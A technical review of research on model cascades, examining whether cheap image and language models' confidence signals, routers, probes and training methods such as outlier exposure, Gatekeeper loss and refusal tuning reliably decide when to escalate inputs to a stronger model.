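On CIFAR-10, noise lowered this score from 0.686 to about 0.35, which means the cheap model went from keeping about two thirds of the possible advantage over random escalation to keeping about one third. The stronger model was still much more accurate. At the mildest of five noise levels, it was right on 84% of the images and the cheap model on 67%. But the cascade's selection of images to escalate got steadily worse. Changing the threshold could not have restored the score, because the score does not depend on a particular threshold.

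On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to below 10%, so even perfect escalation would have recovered little. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes determines which failure occurs, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

**Gradual degradation.** The researchers also ran the cascade on 30-frame sequences in which each image changed gradually through blur, snow, fog, brightness or noise. The cheap model escalated less often on these images than on clean ones.

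| | Clean images | Degrading sequences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: share escalated | 0.505 | 0.34–0.39 |
| CIFAR-10: cascade accuracy | 0.922 | 0.80–0.85 |
| CIFAR-100: share escalated | 0.787 | 0.59–0.62 |
| CIFAR-100: cascade accuracy | 0.744 | 0.51–0.59 |

The CIFAR-10 cascade was answering more images with the cheap model, often wrongly, but to an operator without labels it would seem to be improving. If the stronger model cost ten times as much per image, the cascade's cost would fall by 19% to 27%. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, by 67% under weather effects and 9% under noise.

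The small network escalated less as inputs changed, which conflicts with Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards a cautious guess as inputs become less familiar. If the network had grown less confident, it would have escalated more. Mitra and colleagues do not explain the drop, and they did not test the same network without the Gatekeeper loss, so the cause could be the loss, the small network or the mild, gradual changes in the inputs.

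For the sequences, they report the cascade's accuracy but not each model's separate accuracy. Some of the drop from 0.922 may therefore come from the stronger model doing worse on the images it received, so it is not possible to say how much came from missed escalations.

Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper puts the cascade's accuracy under CIFAR-10 noise between 0.38 and 0.58, but the two models score 0.67 and 0.84 at the mildest noise level, so even random escalation would have scored between those values. It also prints the 17-point gap between the models as 27 points. On CIFAR-100, it claims a tenfold cut in energy use, which is hard to reconcile with a cascade that runs both models on 79% of the images. The falls in deferral quality and escalation rate do not depend on these figures, but the errors are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the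 exact sizes of those falls.

The experiment is also small. It uses one pair of networks on 32-by-32-pixel images with artificial corruptions. The error bars show how results vary between types of corruption, but the paper does not report how much they would vary between training runs with different random starts. Of five versions of the cheap model, the researchers chose the one with the highest accuracy on clean images, which also had the lowest deferral quality on them (0.686, against 0.861 for the highest). A version with better deferral quality might have done better with noise, but the researchers tested only the chosen one on corrupted images.

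Mitra and colleagues suggest adapting the threshold when images degrade. On the degrading sequences, a higher threshold would bring the escalation rate back up. Under noise, it would also recover some errors, but it would escalate more correct answers for each error recovered, because the cheap model's scores separate errors from correct answers less well.

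## Can a small language model tell that a question is beyond it?

Researchers can rarely tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model, so they tend to test instead whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In small models the separation is weak to moderate. In tests from 2026 on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC for spotting wrong answers mostly fell between 0.5 (chance) and 0.8. The confidence percentage a model states in words is usually the weakest signal. Scores computed from its token probabilities or internal activations do better, but they can still miss wrong answers that the model has learned as if they were facts.

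### How to get a confidence score out of a language model

The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have an average log probability of −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Averaging can hide a low probability on the token that determines the answer. If the model answers with a single word of probability 0.3, the score corresponds to 0.3. If it adds ten tokens of probability 0.99 around the same word, the score corresponds to 0.89, though the answer is no more likely to be right.

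Other scores come from asking the model about itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two that later work still uses. For P(True), the model answers a question, then receives the question with its answer and chooses between "true" and "false". The probability it gives to "true" is the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, most answers scored close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped on short answers, and less on long ones such as programs. P(IK), for "I know", is an extra output that the researchers trained to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

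Luong Nguyen's *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) uses a version that needs no training. The model receives the question "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?", and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Stated confidence, which Burleigh used, is cruder still, since the system takes whatever number the model writes.

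Checking whether samples agree relies on the idea that a model that is guessing will answer differently each time. Nguyen has the model answer twice, once with no randomness and once with some, and divides the number of tokens the two answers share by the number of distinct tokens across both. "Paris" and "Paris France" score 1/2. A more careful method, semantic entropy, groups five to ten answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, which takes five to ten times as much computation as one answer.

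A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Training one requires the model's weights and a set of graded answers.

| Signal | Needs an answer first | Needs graded examples | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | yes | no | token probabilities |
| "Can you answer this?" | no | no | token probabilities |
| P(True) | yes | no, but examples help | token probabilities |
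| Stated confidence | usually | no | text only |
| Agreement | yes, several | no | text only |
| Probe, P(IK) | not always | yes | activations |

On multiple-choice tests, a simple way to measure a model's confidence is to take the probability it gives the letter it chose. But that probability only reflects how the option compares with the others, as softmax does with an image classifier's classes. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model (52 billion parameters) chose the new option too rarely.

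### The number a model states

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, with each model giving a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The tests were ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions on which common misconceptions point to a wrong answer. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, where 0.5 is chance, and the models below 2 billion parameters stayed near 0.5. High accuracy did not guarantee a useful confidence score, as Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.509.

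The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Larger models had lower calibration error only because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that models of every size stated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a closely matching pattern in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, where they measured four models on six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions. The last column gives one minus each model's accuracy, which is the calibration error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

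| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.8% | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The 32B model is much better calibrated than the 1.5B model, but each model's calibration is close to what it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.50, so escalating questions below any confidence threshold would do no better than escalating at random.

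A small model may hold a usable signal of whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the entropy of their output probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. It also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in a model's activations that tracks calibration is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence. Prompt wording also affects stated confidence, more so in small models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts that ask for a "probability" or a "confidence" on different scales, and found that larger models' answers were more stable across them.

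Newer and larger models are still overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 frontier models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol could judge whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. Sol's input tokens cost twenty times as much as Luna's. Averaged over five kinds of error, Luna was at least 90% confident in 65% of its decisions, and 77% of those were right. The confident mistakes made up 47% of all its mistakes. Sol was that confident in 88% of its decisions,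 and its confident mistakes made up 69% of its total. The two are not strictly comparable, since Luna's interface returns a probability for each label while Sol writes its own estimate. But if Luna were the cheap model in a cascade that escalated every decision below 90% confidence, it would keep about two thirds of the decisions and get almost a quarter of those wrong.

Stated confidence also does little to help an operator choose a threshold for a new kind of question. Shen chose thresholds for five models on the science questions so that at most 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's threshold accepted 95.9% of its answers, and almost half of those were wrong.

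Recalibrating each model on TruthfulQA itself reduced the excess for Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but kept only 34.8% of answers. It did not help Llama, whose confidence hardly ranked right answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence by a positive constant, so a confidence above one half stays above one half. It therefore cannot calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident and right less than half the time. Llama 3.2 1B was right on 24.8% of TruthfulQA, so temperature scaling could not bring its calibration error below 0.252, and the best temperature reached 0.254.

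(Anyone comparing older TruthfulQA scores should know that in the version Shen obtained, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.)

### Learning to predict "I know"

P(IK) is an early test of whether a model can learn the limits of its knowledge and apply that to new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then trained the whole model, along with a new output, to predict the label.

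The table shows the AUROC for separating questions the 52B model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The first column of scores comes from training on trivia alone, and the second comes from training on the first four tasks together.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
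| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

These models are from 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern of transfer has held up. Ranking questions by P(IK) still worked when the task changed from trivia to arithmetic, but mostly failed on story completion. Calibration transferred poorly. The model was generally underconfident on new tasks, and it gave nearly every story-completion question a low P(IK). In a cascade, underconfidence wastes money on unnecessary escalations but rarely misses a question that should be escalated.

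On maths word problems, however, training on more varied tasks improved the ranking but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. An operator who broadened the training data but kept the old threshold could therefore miss more escalations. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones, which puts a cheap model at a disadvantage.

A similar score erred on the side of caution. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, trained a probe on activations from the 24th layer of Llama 3 models, using questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their cascade used the small model's answer if the probe predicted that the model knew it and the chosen letter had a probability of at least 0.9. On MMLU, a cascade from the 8B to the 70B model answered 83.2% of questions correctly, compared with 83.6% for the 70B model alone, and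 by their estimate saved 36% of the computation.

They then applied the same probe to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. The 8B model got 31.9% right and the 70B model 52.2%. The probe sent only 21 of the 448 questions to the 8B model, which answered 14 of them correctly. It would have got about seven right if the 21 had been picked at random. So the probe still picked out some questions that the small model could answer, and the cascade got only two fewer questions right than the 70B model alone.

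The reported saving in computation was only 3.9%, though, and even that seems too high. Chen and colleagues estimate computation from parameter count, so a pass through the 8B model takes about 11% as much as a pass through the 70B model. The probe needs most of an 8B pass for every question, which is more computation than the 4.7% of the 70B model's work that it avoided. On questions this hard, calling the 70B model directly would probably have taken less computation.

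Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone is not enough for good calibration. They fine-tuned models on the models' own graded answers and report that a thousand examples were enough to beat the baseline methods and generalise well. Training only a layer on top of fixed features was not enough. They also found that many of the estimators worked on other models' answers, which raises a difficulty for cascades.

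An estimator that works for several models may have learned which questions are hard in general, including ones the stronger model would also get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same worry about P(IK). They compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data, and each predicted its own results only somewhat better than it predicted the other's.

### Log-probability against a trained router

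A router chooses which model will answer a question before any model responds, usually based on the question's text. RouteLLM, a 2024 system that many later papers use as a baseline, learns from data on which model's answers people preferred. Nguyen tested whether such training is worth the effort, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the stronger cloud model.

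The trained baseline uses a separate model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar content close together. A logistic regression then learns from the embeddings of 1,000 graded questions which kinds of question the small model handles well. Those questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, and Nguyen tested on about 950 others per model. The second test used 500 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short open answers. All figures below are AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

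| Signal | MMLU-Pro: Qwen 2.5 | MMLU-Pro: Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro: Mistral | TriviaQA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 | 0.782 |
| "Can you answer this?" | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.703 |
| Agreement of two answers | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.604 | not given |
| Trained classifier | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 | 0.546 |

On MMLU-Pro, log-probability clearly beat the classifier only for Qwen, and the other two comparisons were ties. On TriviaQA, the classifier fell almost to chance, scoring 0.512 to 0.564 across models, while log-probability rose to between 0.717 and 0.828 (the abstract gives the upper figure as 0.833). More training data did not help the classifier much. Its scores fluctuated with fewer than 250 examples and were between 0.620 and 0.649 with about 1,000.

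Nguyen attributes the difference to what each score measures. The classifier learns which regions of the embedding space hold easy MMLU-Pro questions, and TriviaQA questions fall in a different region. A classifier trained on Qwen's results did about as well on Llama and Mistral, which suggests that it had learned how hard the questions were and little about which ones a particular model could answer. Log-probability measures how much probability the model assigned to its own answer, and computing it requires no training set that new questions could differ from.

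TriviaQA was unfamiliar to the classifier, but there is no reason to think it was unfamiliar to the language models. It is a public dataset from 2017, and the three models answered 55% to 72% of it correctly, compared with 31% to 44% of MMLU-Pro. The experiment shows that a signal that needs no training keeps working when the questions become easier and the format changes, but it does not test questions outside what the models learned.

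AUROC within each dataset also doesn't measure whether one threshold would work for both. Grading adds noise. On MMLU-Pro, a second language model had to grade most answers, and two such judges disagreed on 13 of the 100 answers they both graded. Nguyen estimates the uncertainty in each AUROC at about 0.05.

The cascade results are weaker than they look. Nguyen ranked MMLU-Pro questions by log-probability and escalated the least confident share. Escalating 20% raised accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3%, while the cloud model alone reached 78.7%. Because the cloud model is much better, escalating any questions would help, so the table includes the accuracy that random escalation would give.

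| Share escalated | Least confident first | At random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

At 20%, choosing questions by log-probability gained less than one point over choosing them by lot. The gap between the models is 42.9 points, so on at least 42.9% of questions only the cloud model was right. A perfect score would have filled the 20% with those and reached 55.8%. (The three small models' separate accuracies average 36.8%, a point above the table's starting figure. From that starting point, the advantage at 20% nearly vanishes.)

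Part of the cause is that about two thirds of the small models' answers were wrong, so even a random question was usually worth escalating. The fifth of questions on which the small models were least confident was probably also harder for the cloud model. An AUROC near 0.68 implies that the small models' accuracy on those questions was well below their average. If so, the cloud model's accuracy must have fallen too, or the gain would have been larger than 9.5 points. In Zellinger and Thomson's formula, this effect is the covariance between escalation and the stronger model's errors, which they expect to be small.

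Nguyen also found that averaging the signals made results worse, most of all for Qwen, where the average of all signals scored 0.523 against 0.714 for log-probability alone. Adding retrieved documents to the "Can you answer this?" prompt helped only when they matched the question closely. When told that a search had found nothing relevant, the models tended towards "no" even on questions they could answer.

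### Do better routers survive a change of questions?

Nguyen's classifier is a simplified version of RouteLLM, which learns from preference data and uses more expressive models. The classifier's collapse on TriviaQA therefore shows what happens to a router whose only input is an embedding, but it does not establish that RouteLLM itself collapses.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger design. They fine-tuned a 7B language model as the router, using 16,000 maths problems on which they had measured how often the small model succeeded. The small model was Qwen2.5 7B, trained further on the same problems, and escalated questions went to a trained 32B model. For comparison, they trained a probe on the small model's activations after it had answered.

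Across one familiar set of maths problems and five unfamiliar sets, the AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.56 for the router, 0.72 for the probe, 0.64 for the mean probability of the answer's tokens, and again 0.50 for stated confidence. The next table compares each cascade's accuracy with that of random escalation at the same rate. The last two rows average over several datasets, so their figures for random escalation are approximate.

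| Questions | Router | Random, same rate | Probe | Random, same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths like the training problems | 61.4% | 61.7% | 63.3% | 62.4% |
| Other maths | 74.4% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| Science and common sense | 65.4% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 65.3% |

The router did no better than random escalation on two of the three rows, including the one that resembled its training data. The probe gained about two points on the unfamiliar questions and one on the familiar ones. Both gains are small, and the researchers measured them with thresholds set to the larger model's accuracy on familiar problems (0.69 in the maths they trained on), rather than the best threshold for each method.

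That fixed threshold did not work for token probabilities. The mean probability ranked answers moderately well, but it almost never fell below 0.69, so the cascade escalated none of the familiar maths problems and only 0.9% of the science and common-sense questions. A long chain of reasoning is mostly predictable tokens, which would keep the average high even when the answer is wrong.

In *DiSRouter*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a small external router cannot know the limits of much larger models and needs retraining whenever a model in the system changes. They instead trained each model to decline questions, and report that this beat RouteLLM and four other routing methods and generalised well to three datasets outside its training. Their approach is a form of training a cheap model to escalate, but their comparison, like the others, suggests that a score that depends on the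 answering model transfers better than one that depends only on the question.

Some results don't fit that rule. P(IK) scores the question before the model has answered, as a router does, and it transferred from trivia to arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.928. The probe of Chen and colleagues also uses only the question, and it still picked out answerable GPQA questions. Like log-probability, both methods use the answering model's own computations, which an embedding from another model does not.

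Routers still have one practical advantage, which is speed. Nguyen's classifier scored a question in less than a millisecond, while log-probability was available only after the model had produced an answer, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds. If the system then escalated, it discarded that answer. Asking "Can you answer this?" took under a second.

### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

Log-probability and agreement both measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are. They detect questions for which the model has learned no particular answer, because its probability is spread over many answers, but they fail when it has learned a wrong answer from its training text.

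Venus is the hottest planet in the solar system, but many people say Mercury because it is closest to the sun. Suppose a small model, asked which planet is hottest, gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.9 and "Venus" 0.1. The log-probability of its answer is high, and if the system draws five samples, at least four will say "Mercury" 92% of the time. A model that chose at random among five planets would give at least four matching answers only about 3% of the time, so a threshold on agreement would easily catch its guessing. Drawing more samples doesn't help with the misconception, since they all come from the same probabilities.

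A fluent falsehood can also have a high average log-probability, even if it isn't a popular error. If a question resembles many others whose answers follow a standard form, the model can write a sentence of that form in which nearly every token is predictable, so one invented name or date has little effect on the average. Nguyen tested only factual questions and warns that log-probability may be less effective on tasks where fluency is a poor guide to correctness.

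Asking the model to judge its own answer does not add new information either, because the model judging "Mercury" is the same one that learned it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models better than answers from larger ones, and suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the questions right, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing, so it favored the wrong options. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B stated slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which produced the lowest AUROC in Shen's study, 0.468. Shen did not measure token probabilities.

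Escalation corrects such errors only if the stronger model has not learned the same misconception. Qwen2.5 14B, from the same family as the 0.5B model, got 78.5% of TruthfulQA right, so it would have corrected most of the small model's mistakes if it had received the questions. A larger model could also check the small model's answers, but it would then have to read every question, which the cascade is meant to avoid.

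## Can a cheap model be trained to escalate on inputs it has never seen?

Training can make a cheap model cautious about unfamiliar inputs, mainly when they resemble the unfamiliar examples it was trained on. There is little evidence that this caution extends to inputs nobody anticipated. Ordinary distillation doesn't teach it, because it trains the student to imitate the teacher on a chosen set of inputs and doesn't constrain how the student behaves on others.

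### Why matching the teacher on familiar inputs is not enough

In the made-up truck-and-cat example, a student can match its teacher perfectly in training and still fail to escalate when it should. Suppose the teacher also has a "handlebars" feature. Its truck logit is 4 times "wheels" minus 4 times "handlebars", and its cat logit is 4 times "fur". For a motorcycle both logits are 0, so the teacher's confidence is 0.5. The student has the same cat logit, but its truck logit is 4 times "wheels". No truck or cat has handlebars, so the two networks give identical probabilities on every training image, yet the student classifies the motorcycle as a truck with a confidence of 0.982.

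More training on the same images would change nothing. Let $h(x)$ be the value of "handlebars" and $w$ the weight the student gives it in the truck logit. The gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sum_x \left(p_{\text{student}}(\text{truck}\mid x) - p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{truck}\mid x)\right) h(x)$$

and $h(x)$ is zero for every truck and cat. Adding an unlabelled motorcycle to the transfer set makes the bracket 0.482 and $h(x)$ equal to 1, so training starts to correct the weight. But somebody has to think of motorcycles first.

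*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls this an identifiability problem, because the transfer set contains too little information to tell a faithful student from an unfaithful one. On handwritten digits, a larger transfer set solved the problem, and the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student and a teacher with the same architecture agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added generated images to the transfer set. With five networks together as the teacher, the best of many ways of varying the training images reached 86% agreement. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much, so much of the agreement comes from the student and teacher both being right.

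The second obstacle, which mattered more, was that the students often failed to match their teachers on the transfer set itself. With heavily altered images, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of its training images. In a simpler test with a ResNet-20, training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised agreement from 79% to 83%. Starting the student from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones raised agreement to nearly 100%, so a faithful student existed that ordinary training did not find.

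Stanton and colleagues found that putting noise or out-of-distribution pictures in the transfer set made the students worse on every measure. This does not rule out the motorcycle remedy, because they tested the students only on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and did not check whether the students had learned how the teacher behaves on unfamiliar pictures.

If the student matched the teacher everywhere, there would be no reason to escalate. The student in a cascade can disagree with the teacher, as long as its confidence is low when it does, but the distillation loss does not train for this on inputs outside the transfer set.

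### What students do inherit

Distilled image classifiers are nevertheless somewhat better at noticing new classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, using the softmax score. They built a separate test for each one:

1. They took classes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection and removed any that overlapped with the thousand known ones.
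2. They measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 images from each remaining class. The more confident it was, the harder the class is for it to detect.
3. They sorted the classes by difficulty, picked eleven groups of a thousand (levels 0 to 10), and measured on fresh images how well confidence separated each group from familiar pictures.

They then compared pairs of models with the same architecture and training, except that one model in each pair had been distilled. Distillation consistently improved detection, and at most levels above 3 it helped more than pretraining on ImageNet-21k or adversarial training. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at the easy levels, but the test classes come from ImageNet-21k. In a companion paper, they found that distillation was also the training method that most improved confidence estimates on familiar data.

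Distillation may help simply by producing more accurate networks, since accuracy correlated more strongly with detection (0.65) than any other factor studied across all the models. Galil and colleagues did not compare students with their own teachers, and they leave open why distillation helped. At level 10 every model was close to chance. All 525 classified more than half of the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look very similar.

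*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a less favourable result on network traffic. Distilled students were no better at detecting unknown traffic than the same student trained directly and then temperature-scaled. At the usual distillation temperature of 4, the student picked up the teacher's pattern of scores, including its poorer detection of near unknowns. Both findings would make sense if students tend to inherit their teacher's confidence pattern, good or bad, but neither study tests this across teachers of varying quality.

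A better-calibrated teacher might help. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of calibrated teachers had lower calibration error when the data shifted and kept "more stable confidence on near-OOD inputs". Stable confidence is useful on a blurred photograph of a known object, but it could be a problem on a new class, because a cascade relies on a drop in confidence to escalate.

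The evidence is less encouraging for language models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) traces some of the facts that student models invent to overconfidence their teachers acquired during reinforcement learning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested models distilled from a reasoning teacher on questions about events after their training data ended, one of the few kinds of question certain to be new to a language model. The distilled models declined to answer 8.15% of these questions.

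*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) shows why an operator might not notice such a change. After distillation, small models gave stereotyped answers to questions that a reference model reliably refused, more often than a control group fine-tuned on answers written by people. The overall refusal rate barely changed. In a cascade, the equivalent would be a small model that escalates at a normal rate but still answers some queries it should escalate.

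Reusing the teacher's own reliability estimates doesn't solve this either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an estimator fitted to the teacher's results overestimates the student's reliability on cases the teacher can handle but the student can't, which are the cases a cascade should escalate. According to the survey, transferring calibration to smaller student agents is largely untested.

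### Training on sample outliers

The direct remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in training and tell the model to be unsure about them. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[\text{CE}(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\text{CE}(f(x'), u)\right]$$

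Here CE is cross-entropy, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is a collection of outliers, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ known classes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. For the motorcycle, with probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, that term is 2.02. Its minimum is 0.69, reached when both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient on the "handlebars" weight is no longer zero, and this method needs no teacher.

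Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure on a wide range of outlier pictures, in this case from 597 other classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images, and it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance, such as an odd style.

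A cascade would recover part of that loss by sending the images the network was now unsure about to the stronger model. The amount recovered would depend on whether the new errors came with low confidence, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy.

The other way to use outliers is to train the classifier to put them in an extra class, "none of these", and escalate when that class's probability is high. Unlike the softmax score, the extra class can separate an input that fits no known class from one that fits two. This distinction matters less for a cascade, which should escalate both, than for a system that rejects unknown objects.

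Li and colleagues tested how well a "none of these" class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes than to the outliers. They conclude that an extra class works only when the outliers in training represent those the model will meet, and cite driving as a case where every unexpected input is different.

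This experiment used only two outlier classes, so it shows how the method fails but gives little evidence of how often. In the test by Rashid and colleagues described earlier, an extra class trained on a much broader collection of images caught most unfamiliar inputs, though it missed more of them on CIFAR-100, where the known classes are more numerous and more alike. Training on a broader collection clearly helps, but whether it helps enough depends on how similar the unfamiliar inputs the model meets in use are to the known classes.

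### Training on the model's own mistakes

Collecting outliers means guessing what will arrive. The Gatekeeper loss avoids the guess by using the cheap model's own errors. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, first train the small model normally and then fine-tune it with

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = y_i} \text{CE}(p_i, y_i) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i \neq y_i} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$$

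where $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution on example $i$, $\hat y_i$ its answer, $y_i$ the right one and $\mathcal{U}$ the uniform distribution. The first sum rewards confidence on right answers. The second penalises any departure from uniform on wrong ones. The student that called a 3 an 8, with probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, would incur a penalty of about 1.9, which falls to zero when all ten digits are equally likely.

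The second term doesn't include the correct label, so it teaches the model to doubt its answer without helping it find a better one. As a result, the model partly stops learning to get its hard examples right. Rabanser and colleagues consistently found this trade-off. With a low $\alpha$, the small model's confidence separated errors from correct answers better, but its accuracy dropped. With a high $\alpha$, accuracy held steady, but escalation improved little.

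Fine-tuning a cheap model to escalate better can improve the cascade even if it makes the cheap model less accurate. Suppose the cheap model answers 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly and escalates 200, of which it got 100 wrong. If the stronger model answers every escalated input correctly, the cascade is 90% accurate. If the cheap model answers only 750 inputs correctly after fine-tuning, but all 200 inputs it escalates are ones it got wrong, the cascade is 95% accurate.

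The paper reports improvements on image, text and vision-language tasks. For one pair of language models, Gemma 2B escalating to Gemma 7B, it claims that deferral performance rose 7-fold on the easier of two sets of school science questions and 10-fold on the harder. Deferral performance runs from 0 for random escalation to 1 for ideal escalation, so a tenfold gain implies that the untuned model scored at most 0.1, barely better than chance. Instructing the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help.

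Rabanser and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each model on parts of the same dataset. So the errors used in Gatekeeper training come from hard but familiar inputs, never from unfamiliar ones such as a motorcycle. When Mitra and colleagues added noise to the images, as described earlier, a Gatekeeper-trained model lost about half of its advantage over random escalation.

### Teaching a language model to decline

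Refusal tuning applies a similar idea to language models. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) compares what a model already knows with what its fine-tuning data require. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method in two stages. The first finds questions that the model gets wrong, and the second fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to those questions. *R-Tuning* reports that the ability to refuse, which it calls a "meta-skill", carried over to datasets from outside the training domain.

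Later work is more sceptical. *KARL* (2026) argues that such training makes models memorise particular refusal patterns, and that each model needs its own labels because models differ in their knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites findings that tuned models may abstain too much or keep inventing answers.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a model knows. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the original model answered it correctly, so lucky guesses count as knowledge. *REIN* (2026) samples a group of answers during reinforcement learning and treats the question as known if at least one is right. It then penalises abstention on those questions and rewards "I don't know" on the rest. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random would get at least one of eight samples right about 90% of the time, so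 this rule would treat most of the questions it guesses on as known. The rule works better on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

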